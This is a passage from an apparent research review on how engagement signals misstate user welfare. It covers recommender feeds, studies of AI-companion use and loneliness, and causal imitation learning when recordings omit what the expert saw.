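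*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that watch time and stated satisfaction both rose in a seven-day randomised test of a similar idea on another short-video platform. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects for bias in satisfaction data and also reports gains over seven days, in retention, viewing and interactions such as likes and comments. By Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning, a joint rise in viewing and stated satisfaction is encouraging, because the two would tend to diverge if the feed were only becoming harder to stop watching. But a week is too short to show whether users later regret the time or leave. Asking about the video also leaves out the circumstances in which it was watched. Someone awake at 3 a.m. can truthfully answer that a video matched her interests and still wish she were asleep.

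Other tests count viewing as satisfaction. Under the heading "User Satisfaction", *NEXT* (2026) reports a 0.53% rise in watch time in a trial on a platform with about 100 million users. *MTRec* (2025) trains a model of how satisfied users are, on the grounds that a click doesn't prove satisfaction, but takes a 7% rise in viewing time as evidence that recommendations improved. If people can watch more without being better off, a rise in viewing can't show that either method has solved the problem.

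Controls give users another way to state their wishes. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes a "Not Interested" button that informs Facebook's ranking. User satisfaction is a poor test of whether such a control works. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied, and other research in which users didn't notice the large effects of working controls. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting users steer a feed in ordinary language. A user could then explain, for instance, that she can't sleep and wants something dull.

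She could also choose in advance. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proves that an observer who treats a tempted person as rational can't recover the preferences she had before the temptation. The observer can recover them by asking her to compare menus, which are sets of options she might have later. For a feed, this would mean asking which kind she wants tomorrow. This works well against temptation but can fail when her circumstances change. For example, when she is rested, she might ban videos that would help her through a sleepless night.

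### Treating behaviour as a noisy sign of value

Milli and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require anyone to set the weights on clicks, replies and other responses by hand. They treat value as a hidden variable *V*, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if she doesn't, and estimate

P(*V* = 1 given everything she did with the item).

Nobody observes *V*, so the researchers need what they call an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning they are willing to assume. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people never click it for something they value. Roughly, if people who linger on a tweet seldom go on to click the button, lingering is a sign of value.

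To make this precise, Milli and colleagues drew a network showing which actions depend on which. For example, a user has to open a notification before she can reply to the tweet. They also assumed that the anchor is informative whatever else the user did, that it doesn't lead to other actions, and that once she has clicked it, her earlier clicks add no information about value. Finally, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that people valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's choices. They call this last step a heuristic that needs care, because an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more clicks without providing more value.

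Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of notifications involving millions of users. A click gave a 0.65 probability that the user valued the item, watching a video 0.77, replying 0.93, and lingering for more than 12 seconds 0.95. In an earlier version of the network, most of these actions seemed to reduce the probability of value. That version left out that people often open a tweet before deciding they want to see fewer like it. Once the researchers added that connection, the estimates became sensible.

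The model can also account for circumstances recorded in the log. Heavy use of the app after a notification gave a 0.91 probability of value if the user had come from her phone's home screen, but only 0.64 if she had clicked on the notification inside the app. In the second case she was already using Twitter, so the notification explains less of her activity.

Sleeplessness is harder to include because the log doesn't contain it. Milli and colleagues start from even odds that a user values a tweet, so a probability of 0.95 that she values one she lingers on means that she is about 18 times as likely to linger on a tweet she values as on one she doesn't. If a sleepless user is ten times as likely as usual to linger on tweets she doesn't value, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the correct probability is 0.65, the same as for an ordinary click, but the model would still give 0.95.

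The evidence for the method is also limited. Milli and colleagues checked only whether the estimates were in a plausible order. They reported no engagement figures, reasoning that a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by it. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers and checking whether users complain or leave after a platform adopts the measure. *Mend the Measurement Gap* extends the general approach to short videos, treating signals such as watch time as noisy evidence of a hidden state.

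### Modelling the user's state

A more direct remedy is to estimate the user's condition and interpret her behaviour in light of it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) does this for fatigue caused by the feed. It models each user's interest as a hidden quantity that falls as she keeps watching, and uses it to learn when to suggest a break. The aim is to sustain long-term engagement, so a break succeeds if it keeps her using the platform. The model does not cover insomnia or loneliness that began before she opened the app.

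Many such conditions are beyond the individual's control. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, argue that well-being depends on circumstances such as income, housing and access to health care, so engagement is a poor measure of it. A nurse relaxing after a late shift and a student with insomnia may leave similar viewing logs at 3 a.m., though only the student would rather be asleep.

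A platform could try to tell them apart by asking them or analysing their data, but this raises other problems. Stray and colleagues point out that privacy counts against inferring whether a user has a particular disease, even when early help would benefit her. They also ask whether a platform that detects an eating disorder should refuse a user's request for dieting videos. Even if a platform knows a user's state, it may not use that knowledge to help her. A platform that knew who was lying awake could offer them something restful, or it could show them the videos that are hardest to stop watching, which would score better if the objective were still total viewing.

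## AI companions: heavy use by lonely people

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They include dedicated services such as Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants such as ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year and 4% did so daily. A company can count these users' minutes and messages as engagement, as video platforms do. But several studies find that people who talk to chatbots more are lonelier, so long conversations may not be a good sign. A user may also tell a chatbot that she is lonely, which gives it information that a video feed lacks.

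### Two directions and a loop

One explanation for heavy use by lonely people is that companions make people lonely, perhaps because evenings with a chatbot replace evenings with friends. Researchers call this social displacement. Another is the social compensation hypothesis, which holds that people with few human contacts turn to other sources of connection to meet their emotional needs. In that case, lonely people use chatbots to relieve their loneliness, and blaming the chatbots for it reverses cause and effect. Both explanations could also be true, with loneliness leading to use that deepens the loneliness and leads to more use.

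A simple model shows why the correlation can't settle the matter. Let *L* be a person's loneliness and *U* her use of a companion, both measured from the average:

*L* = *bU* + other causes of loneliness

*U* = *aL* + other causes of use.

If the other causes of use and loneliness are unrelated to each other and equally variable, each extra unit of use goes with (*a* + *b*)/(1 + *a*²) extra units of loneliness. This is about 0.30 in all four rows of the table. The last two columns show what happens if the company pushes use up by one unit, or if events in people's lives add one unit of loneliness.

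| Explanation | *a* | *b* | Push on use: change in loneliness | Worse lives: change in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use causes loneliness | 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Loneliness causes use | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.11 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| Loneliness causes use, which relieves it | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.12 | +0.47 |

A company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations would harm users in the first and third rows, waste their time in the second and help them in the fourth. Its logs would look much the same in every case. In every row but the first, its measure of success would rise whenever users' lives got worse.

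### Surveys at a single moment

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (originally titled *The Rise of AI Companions*), surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to give this reason, as the social compensation hypothesis predicts, and those who gave it reported lower well-being.

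The link with network size was small and depended on how the researchers measured companionship. It fell just short of statistical significance when they looked for words such as "friend" in users' descriptions of their chatbots, and it disappeared when they classified the chat logs that some users donated. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to name companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, which doesn't fit the hypothesis well.

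Overall intensity of use, by contrast, was not linked to social network size, and more intensive users reported higher well-being. But among people who came mainly for companionship, intensive use was associated with especially low well-being. A company that looked only at total use would miss this group. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests causation in its headline, but the survey measured everything at a single point in time, and loneliness was only one of six items in its well-being score.

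Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. The 168 who had recently used AI for company, for reassurance or to express their feelings were less lonely than the rest, averaging 5.01 against 5.87 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, even though they had smaller networks of family and friends.

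The gap was 0.95 points after adjusting for health, income, bereavement and similar factors, and widened to 1.24 after also adjusting for the size of people's networks. Small networks apparently led people to use companions and also made them lonelier, which hid part of the difference, much as bad evenings hid the benefit of the comforting show. The gap was also wider among people with few contacts, at 1.61 points for the lower quartile of connectedness and 0.67 for the upper quartile.

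A companion that relieves loneliness would produce this result, but less lonely people may also have been more willing to try one. Users were better educated and more confident with phone apps. Chen and colleagues adjusted for both differences, but they had no record of how lonely people were before they started, and they acknowledge that reverse causation is possible.

Among the users, each extra point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. One of the dependence items was about relying on AI to calm down when upset. Lonely people may need to do this more often, so loneliness could also increase dependence. How often people used AI had no clear link with loneliness once the researchers accounted for dependence.

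### Which came first?

Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or chatbot use changes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for social purposes, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn also used a single question about emotional isolation, and on that measure increased use did predict increased isolation. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that isolation also predicted later use.

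The path from loneliness to use therefore appears with both measures, but the reverse path appears with only one. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Hedrih reports that people who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later but did not turn to chatbots more. This counts against the simple explanation that people use chatbots to compensate for lost connection. Perhaps too few people had breakups for an effect to show, or their friends supported them.

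Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and then 439 of them again about a year later. Their main model has two equations. For intensity of use, with every quantity in standard deviations, the estimates were

use at second survey = 0.42 × use at first survey + controls

well-being at second survey = 0.75 × earlier well-being − 0.08 × current use − 0.03 × earlier use + controls.

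Heavy users tended to remain so (0.42), and people who were heavy users at the second survey had slightly lower well-being than their earlier scores predicted (−0.08). Zhang and colleagues multiplied these two numbers to get an indirect link of −0.03 between early use and later well-being through sustained use. The direct link, also −0.03, was indistinguishable from zero.

The first equation includes neither earlier well-being nor earlier loneliness, so the study did not test whether lonely people went on to use companions more. The −0.08 coefficient also relates two answers from the same survey, so it could reflect people talking to chatbots more when their year went badly, even if use has no effect. Given how much variation the two equations leave unexplained, a fall of one standard deviation in well-being would have to raise use by only about 0.15 standard deviations to produce the whole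 coefficient.

The evidence for displacement has the same weakness. More intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey. Someone who talks to a chatbot because she has nobody to visit would give the same answers as someone who stopped visiting friends because of the chatbot.

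### Correcting for people who dropped out

Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Lighter users and people with lower well-being were more likely to return. This could distort the results if, for example, heavy users returned only when their lives were going well.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, a two-step method for samples with selective dropout. The first step estimates each person's chance of returning from her first-survey answers and the number of tasks she had previously completed on Prolific. If *z* is her predicted score, the second step calculates

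λ = φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ is the area to its left. People who returned against the odds have a high λ. Adding λ to the later equations allows for the possibility that whatever unrecorded reason brought them back also affected their well-being.

The correction for dropout is most convincing when it uses something that affects whether people return but has no other connection with the outcome. The researchers used the number of completed tasks, which strongly predicted who came back, and left it out of the well-being equations. However, people who fill in online surveys all day may also have fewer people to see, which would give the number of tasks another connection with the outcome. The correction term, λ, made little difference to the well-being estimates, though it did predict time spent with other people. Even a perfect correction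 would deal only with who left the study, so it could not show whether low well-being came before heavy use.

### When participants choose their own dose

A randomised trial can show whether offering people an AI companion changes their loneliness, but it doesn't randomise how much they use it. Suppose 100 people receive a chatbot and 100 do not. Everyone starts with a loneliness score of 2, and in each group 30 people have a bad month that would raise their score to 3. With the chatbot, those 30 talk for 20 minutes a day, and their score rises only to 2.7. The other 70 talk for 5 minutes a day, with no effect.

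| | 30 people with a bad month | 70 people with an ordinary month | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness without chatbot | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.30 |
| Loneliness with chatbot | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.21 |
| Minutes a day with chatbot | 20 | 5 | 9.5 |

Comparing the two groups correctly shows a small benefit, but comparing heavy and light users within the chatbot group makes heavy use look harmful, because heavy users end up 0.7 points lonelier than light users. Adjusting for initial loneliness would not fix this, since everyone started at the same level.

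This problem affects the best-known finding of a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Participants decided how long to talk each day, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

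People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the month, even after adjustment for their loneliness and socialising at the start. This pattern could have arisen because people whose month went badly talked to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues say they cannot establish causation. They also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the month could reflect holidays or the season.

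Self-chosen time also complicates the comparison between voice and text, even though the researchers assigned those modes at random. They report that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time. But the assigned mode affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and expressive-voice users averaged 6.2, so six minutes a day is more than most text users spent but typical for the expressive voice. If lonely people talk longer, the six-minute text user is more likely to be lonely, and voice will look better even if it makes no difference. Adjusting for later mood caused a similar problem in the study of Sunday walks.

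### Trials that fix the dose

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, avoided most of this problem by keeping use nearly equal. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. In both groups, the people who finished (155 in total) did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, and the researchers checked their screenshots. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

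With fewer than 80 people in each group, however, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Its participants also had not necessarily wanted a companion. Ten minutes a day with an assigned chatbot may do little for someone with plenty of friends, and that result may not predict well what happens when a lonely person talks to one for three hours.

Some of the trial's other findings are correlations within the chatbot group. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had more positive effects on their relationships. Those reports may be accurate, or people who enjoyed the chats may have rated Replika more highly on both measures. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, so return visits are a poor sign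 that an app is meeting a social need.

In a larger trial, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 people talk with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each person to one version and to either emotional or political topics.

The warmer versions had no discernible effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated difference from the colder versions was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Making the AI friendlier therefore seems to make little difference to loneliness over a month of short chats. But everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of talking to one at all.

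Talking to an AI about emotional topics for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking to it about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional chats had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. The politics group had better emotional health than these people, and the emotional group had about the same. That suggests a missed benefit more than harm, though the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies.

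The trial also measured liking a chatbot separately from wanting more of it. In the first session, users rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher on average for both sadness when conversations ended and intention to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one, the researchers estimate that one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A company that judged its chatbot's value by demand would count that person as a success.

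A companion may still help in the moment. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness, and Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the relief as comparable to what people get from talking to another person. Kirk and colleagues also found that right after a chat, warmer versions improved mood slightly more than colder ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, although this advantage shrank over the month. A chat could relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely the person is a month later. That relief would still be a good reason to return, as with other choices people make to improve their mood, and a lonely person would have that reason more often.

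### How far each direction is established

The evidence better supports the view that loneliness leads to companion use than the reverse. In Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, this pattern appeared with both measures of loneliness, and the link between companion use and small social networks among Character.AI users also suggests it. However, no experiment has shown it, and the links are modest. Most lonely people presumably turn to something other than AI companions.

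Short trials that assign a fixed amount of use test for an effect in the opposite direction, and they rule out large average effects over three or four weeks. They don't rule out harm from heavy use over a year, and an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers assign anyone three hours a day with a companion. The long surveys show some sign of such harm, but the estimates are small and mostly come from comparisons that could reflect reverse causation. Evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is weaker still, because it requires showing both effects in the same people. The most direct support for a loop comes from Folk and Dunn's single question about isolation.

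Averages may also hide opposite effects on different people. A companion could comfort someone who can't leave the house but keep someone else from phoning a friend. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites both a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people, and research linking intensive use to dependence.

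### Measuring something other than conversation length

An operator could start by asking a random sample of users how lonely they are, and again some months later. The scale that Chen and colleagues used has only three questions, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. The sample should include people who have stopped using the service, since they may have left because they made friends or because the chatbot made them miserable. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had stopped, and a log of current conversations would not include them.

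Chen and colleagues suggest that community health staff ask older people what they want from the conversations, whether they have other people to confide in, whether they get upset when the app is unavailable and whether they find it hard to stop. An operator could ask users the same questions, and also how much time they spend with people in person. The answers would help distinguish a user with no one to talk to from one who is neglecting friends. They would not amount to a diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues warn against using their dependence scale to make one.

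To learn whether a feature reduces loneliness, the operator could give it to a random half of users and compare the loneliness of everyone in both halves, however long they talked. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest waiting several weeks before comparing, because people's first impressions of a warm chatbot exaggerate how much they will keep liking it. To learn how time spent talking affects loneliness, the operator could randomly vary a daily limit and use the limit as an instrumental variable. But being cut off could also upset people, which would affect their loneliness by a route other than time.

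Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, while encouraging her to see other people. This would make sense if long conversations were displacing her friends, but if she talks for hours because she has no one else, it would withdraw support when she most needs it. A rule based on length alone would treat a recent widow and a man avoiding his family the same way. In their trial, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text, although those users had again chosen how long to talk.

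## Learning from drivers who see what the camera misses

Chatbot logs seldom show why people are using the chatbot, and researchers can rarely check what the logs leave out. Driving is a simpler case. Developers train self-driving cars partly on recordings of human drivers, who react to many things that a recording may omit, such as a horn, a slippery road or the brake lights of the car ahead. Researchers can model each omission with a few equations and calculate how much it distorts what the car learns.

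Imitation learning is learning from a skilled person's recorded behaviour, and it has two main methods. Behavioural cloning copies what the expert did in each recorded situation. With IRL, the machine infers a reward function and chooses the actions that maximise it. Both methods normally assume that the machine sees whatever the expert saw. Researchers in causal imitation learning drop that assumption and work out when a machine can still do as well as the expert. Causal IRL is the form of causal imitation learning that builds on IRL instead of cloning.

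### A tail light the drone can't see

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example based on drone footage of highways. The drone films from above, so it misses the tail light of the car ahead, which the driver behind can see.

Let *U* be 1 if the car ahead is slowing down and 0 if it isn't, with equal probability. The driver's action *X* is 1 if she accelerates and 0 if she holds back. She watches the tail light and accelerates exactly when the car ahead isn't slowing, so *X* = not *U*. The outcome *Y* is 1 if she ends up at a good distance from the car ahead and 0 if she doesn't. Here *Y* = *X* xor *U*, which is 1 when exactly one of *X* and *U* is 1. Her reward is α*Y*, where α is a positive number that the machine isn't given.

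| | Car ahead slows | Car ahead doesn't slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate** | 0 | α |
| **Hold back** | α | 0 |

The driver always picks the action worth α, so she earns α on average.

Now suppose a machine copies how often she takes each action. She accelerates half the time, and nothing in the footage indicates when to do it, so the machine accelerates at random half the time, regardless of the car ahead. It therefore lands in each of the four cells a quarter of the time and earns 0.5α.

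Standard IRL goes wrong in a less obvious way. The footage does show the distance *Y*, and the machine knows that more *Y* is better. It looks at every recording in which the driver accelerated and finds that *Y* was always 1. It looks at every recording in which she held back and finds the same. If it treats these averages as the effects of the two actions, it predicts that a car that accelerates with probability *p* will earn

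α × [*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1] = α.

The answer is α for any value of *p*, so every policy (rule for choosing actions) looks exactly as good as the driver's, and the machine can return any of them. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of "always accelerate", which earns α when the car ahead keeps its speed and nothing when it slows, with a true average of 0.5α.

The machine's averages describe the footage correctly. But the driver accelerated only when it was safe, so the footage shows acceleration only on clear roads, and the machine can't learn from it what would happen if the car accelerated behind a slowing one. The observer in the comforting show example was misled in the same way.

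An observer who fitted the choice formula to this footage would also get the driver's values wrong. She accelerates half the time, so she would seem not to care whether she accelerates, though she has opposite preferences in the two circumstances.

No algorithm can get more than 0.5α from this footage, because without any information about *U*, every policy picks the right action half the time. Standard IRL's particular failing is that it predicts twice that amount, with no indication of the error. The remedy is to film the tail light, because once *U* is in the data, copying the driver is enough to get the full α.

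### When a hidden influence does no harm

Cloning and standard IRL are both safe under the assumption of no unobserved confounding, which means that nothing outside the record influences both the action and its outcome. The tail light example violates this assumption because the slowing car affects both the driver's braking and the resulting distance.

A hidden influence is harmless if it affects only the action. In another version of the example, Bareinboim and colleagues let *U* stand for the driver's own operating errors. She accelerates 90% of the time, and accelerating produces the good distance whatever *U* is. A machine that copies her frequencies earns 0.9α, just as she does. Standard IRL correctly learns that accelerating always works, so it accelerates every time and earns α without repeating her errors.

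Imitation can sometimes succeed even when hidden causes are more entangled than this. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first presented in 2020) gives the exact condition for imitation to succeed in a single decision. The condition uses a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each thing it directly affects.

Their driving diagram has four items: the traffic (the speeds and positions that the drone records), the tail light (which the drone doesn't record), the driver's action, and her reward. The traffic affects the other three. The tail light affects the action and the reward, and the action affects the reward. To apply the test, the analyst erases the arrow from the action to the reward. Any remaining route between the two is a backdoor path, a connection that doesn't come from the action's effect. Imitation can succeed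 if the machine has access to recorded items that block every backdoor path. Bareinboim and colleagues call the general version the imitation backdoor condition.

In the driving diagram, one backdoor path runs from the action back to the tail light and on to the reward. Nothing on that path is in the footage, so the condition fails. In a worked example, the machine gets only half the driver's reward, even though it copies her behaviour separately for each traffic situation.

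We can remove the arrow from the tail light to the reward if the driver reacts to the light out of habit but the speeds and positions already determine how good each action is. All remaining backdoor paths then pass through the traffic, which the drone records. A machine that accelerates as often as she does in each traffic situation will therefore match her average reward without seeing the light.

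Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If no set of recorded items blocks the paths, the diagram alone can't guarantee a match, though a match is sometimes still possible with the numbers in a particular dataset. They also show that matching someone's performance is a different problem from measuring it. In one of their diagrams, a machine can match the expert even though nobody can calculate how well either performs.

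Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim later extended the condition to sequences of decisions, where a machine doesn't have to copy an early action well if a later action cancels its effect. A poor choice of lane, for instance, may not matter if the car will change lanes before the exit.

To measure the typical harm from confounding, Bareinboim and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four small diagrams. Ordinary cloning missed the expert's average outcome by an average of 0.27% in the worst diagram. Cloning with the right inputs missed it by about 0.04% or 0.05% in the three diagrams that allowed a solution. Confounding therefore did far less harm in these random models than in the tail light example, which the researchers built to show the problem. But real hidden causes are not random, since experts attend to things that matter, as drivers do with tail lights. The things an expert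 notices and a camera misses are therefore likely to be among the more damaging omissions.

### Planning for the least favourable reward function

Cloning can at best equal the expert. In Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the aim is to carry the same ideas over to IRL, which can sometimes do better. The core of the method is a game between the machine and an imaginary opponent. In the form that Bareinboim and colleagues give, the machine looks for

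ν* = min over π, max over *R*, of { E[*R*(*Y*)] − E_π[*R*(*Y*)] }.

Here π is the machine's policy and *R* is a reward function from a family the analyst considers possible. The first term is the driver's average reward, and the second is the machine's. For any policy the machine proposes, the opponent chooses the reward function that makes the machine fall furthest behind the driver. The machine picks the policy that minimizes this worst shortfall.

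If ν* is zero or negative, the machine does at least as well as the driver under every reward function in the family, including the true one if the family contains it. The guarantee also requires the machine to calculate its own average reward correctly. In the tail light example, standard IRL calculated it from raw averages and got a shortfall of zero when the true shortfall was 0.5α. Causal IRL considers only policies whose results the analyst can calculate from the footage and the diagram.

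The machine can achieve a shortfall of zero without learning anything about the reward. The quantity in braces equals

the sum over outcomes *y* of *R*(*y*) × [*P*(*y*) − *P*_π(*y*)],

where *P*(*y*) is how often the driver produces outcome *y*, and *P*_π(*y*) is how often the machine does. If the machine produces every outcome exactly as often as the driver, each bracket is zero, and so is the sum, whatever *R* is.

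To beat the driver, the machine needs information about the reward from somewhere else. Ruan and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who accelerates at random. Let *z* be 0 or 1 depending on the traffic, which the footage shows, and suppose that accelerating is right when *z* is 0 and wrong when it is 1. The random driver earns 0.5 on average. The analyst doesn't know the reward function but assumes that it has the form

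α*x* + β*z* − γ*xz*, with 0 < α < γ.

Accelerating adds a positive amount, α, when *z* is 0 and a negative amount, α − γ, when *z* is 1. Accelerating only when *z* is 0 is therefore best for every reward function in the family, and a machine that does so earns 1, twice as much as the driver. All the information about good driving came from the analyst's assumption that α is positive and smaller than γ, and none from the driver's random behaviour.

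One test in the same paper used real car speeds from the drone footage. Cloning with the right inputs matched the expert and causal IRL did best, while the ordinary versions of both methods did worse. However, the researchers wrote the reward function for this test themselves and gave causal IRL a hint about its shape. The result supports the mathematics when the diagram and the hint are correct, but it isn't evidence about what real motorists want.

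### Bounds in place of an answer

Sometimes the footage omits something important and the diagram offers no way to make up for it. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Ruan, Zhang and colleagues studied long sequences of decisions in which a hidden cause may affect the immediate reward, the next situation, or both. They proved that if it affects both, no policy is guaranteed to do as well as the expert. For any policy the machine follows, the expert does better in some world that fits the data and the diagram.

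The data still limit how bad things can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the expert took action *x* a share *P*(*x*) of the time, and that the recorded reward averaged *r*(*x*) when she did. The true average reward of always taking *x* then lies between

*r*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) and *r*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) + 1 − *P*(*x*).

In the tail light example with α equal to 1, the driver accelerated on half the occasions and always earned 1. On the other half she held back, and the footage can't show what accelerating would have earned. It might have been 0 every time or 1 every time, so always accelerating earns between 0.5 and 1 on average. Standard IRL in effect assumed 1, but the true value was 0.5. A builder who saw this range would know that the car might do half as well as the driver, and could look for better footage before putting the car on the road.

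If the hidden cause affects only the reward or only the next situation, planning with such bounds can sometimes restore the guarantee. Ruan and colleagues handle a hidden effect on rewards by having the machine plan with the lower bound, which gives little credit to actions that the expert rarely took in the same situation. The machine then calculates the worst shortfall, and the guarantee holds if that shortfall is zero or less. In a simulated driving task where the expert knew about conditions such as slippery roads and the machine didn't, this method did better than ordinary cloning and a standard form of IRL. The researchers also tested the approach on hidden effects on the next situation, using hospital records that omit some of what clinicians know.

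The wider the bounds, the less useful they are. For an action the expert took one time in ten, the range covers at least nine-tenths of the scale, so the machine learns almost nothing about it. Observers often most want to know about the actions people rarely take, such as how someone would spend her evenings if those evenings stopped being bad.

### Causes that the expert doesn't see either

So far we have assumed that the expert sees everything that matters. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes causes that the expert responds to but the machine can't see from disturbances that neither can see.

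They use the example of airline tickets. Staff set a profit margin, knowing about holidays and events that push up demand. The final price also includes operating costs, which fluctuate and which the staff don't know when they set the margin. A dataset of prices omits both demand and costs. A machine that imitates the staff should try to work out the demand, because the staff were responding to it, but should ignore the cost fluctuations, which didn't affect their choice of margin.

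An observer inferring values needs the same distinction. If fuel costs push prices up, an observer who treats the final prices as the staff's choices will conclude that the staff wanted to charge more.

In symbols, the recorded action at step *t* is

*a*_t = π_E(*s*_t, *o*_t) + *n*_t,

where π_E is the expert's policy, *s*_t is the recorded situation, *o*_t is what only the expert sees, and *n*_t is the unseen disturbance, which averages zero. Shao and colleagues assume that the disturbance is unrelated to anything more than *k* steps earlier. The record up to step *t* − *k* can then serve as an instrumental variable, because it helps predict the current situation but has no connection with the current disturbance. The machine looks for a policy whose errors average zero whatever that earlier record contains:

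average of [*a*_t − π(*h*_t)], given *h*_(t−k), = 0,

where *h*_t is the whole record up to step *t*. The policy uses the whole record because demand leaves traces in it. If prices have been high for a fortnight, it is probably a holiday season. The tail light example has only one step, so no such trace was available, but on a real road the driver may already have been slowing for several seconds.

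Shao and colleagues tested the method on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to travel at a changing target speed known only to the expert. Each machine learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps. The new method came closest to the expert in all four tasks. In the ticket task, ordinary cloning did little better than acting at random, and giving it the whole record didn't help. An older method that removes the disturbance but ignores what the expert sees did better than cloning but worse than the new method. The new method's advantage shrank as the disturbance lasted longer. When it lasted 20 steps in the ticket task, the new method did about as well as the older one, because events 20 steps earlier give little information about current demand.

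The theory limits how far the method can fall short of the expert, but it doesn't guarantee a match. The limit is higher when the record reveals less about what she saw, and it grows with the square of the number of steps. The method also needs the disturbance to add to the action in a simple way, and the analyst usually can't check the value of *k*. Shao and colleagues say that the method doesn't suit every setting and give healthcare as an example, because hidden causes there tend to act in more complicated ways.

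### A compass that the wind disturbs

Most of these tests involved short tasks or only a few variables. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) used tasks of up to 2,000 steps. In one, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind. The expert knows which way the robot's body is facing. The machine learning from the expert has only a compass, whose reading depends on both the robot's direction and the wind.

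The compass predicts what the expert will do, although it doesn't cause anything in the maze. If the wind usually blows from one side during the recordings, the machine may learn that a certain reading means "turn right". When the wind changes, the same reading goes with a different direction, and the machine walks into walls. The causal methods use the backdoor condition to choose their inputs, so they leave out the compass and use the robot's position, joints and speed. In a second task, a simulated humanoid crosses a maze during earth tremors, which disturb a vibration sensor in a similar way.

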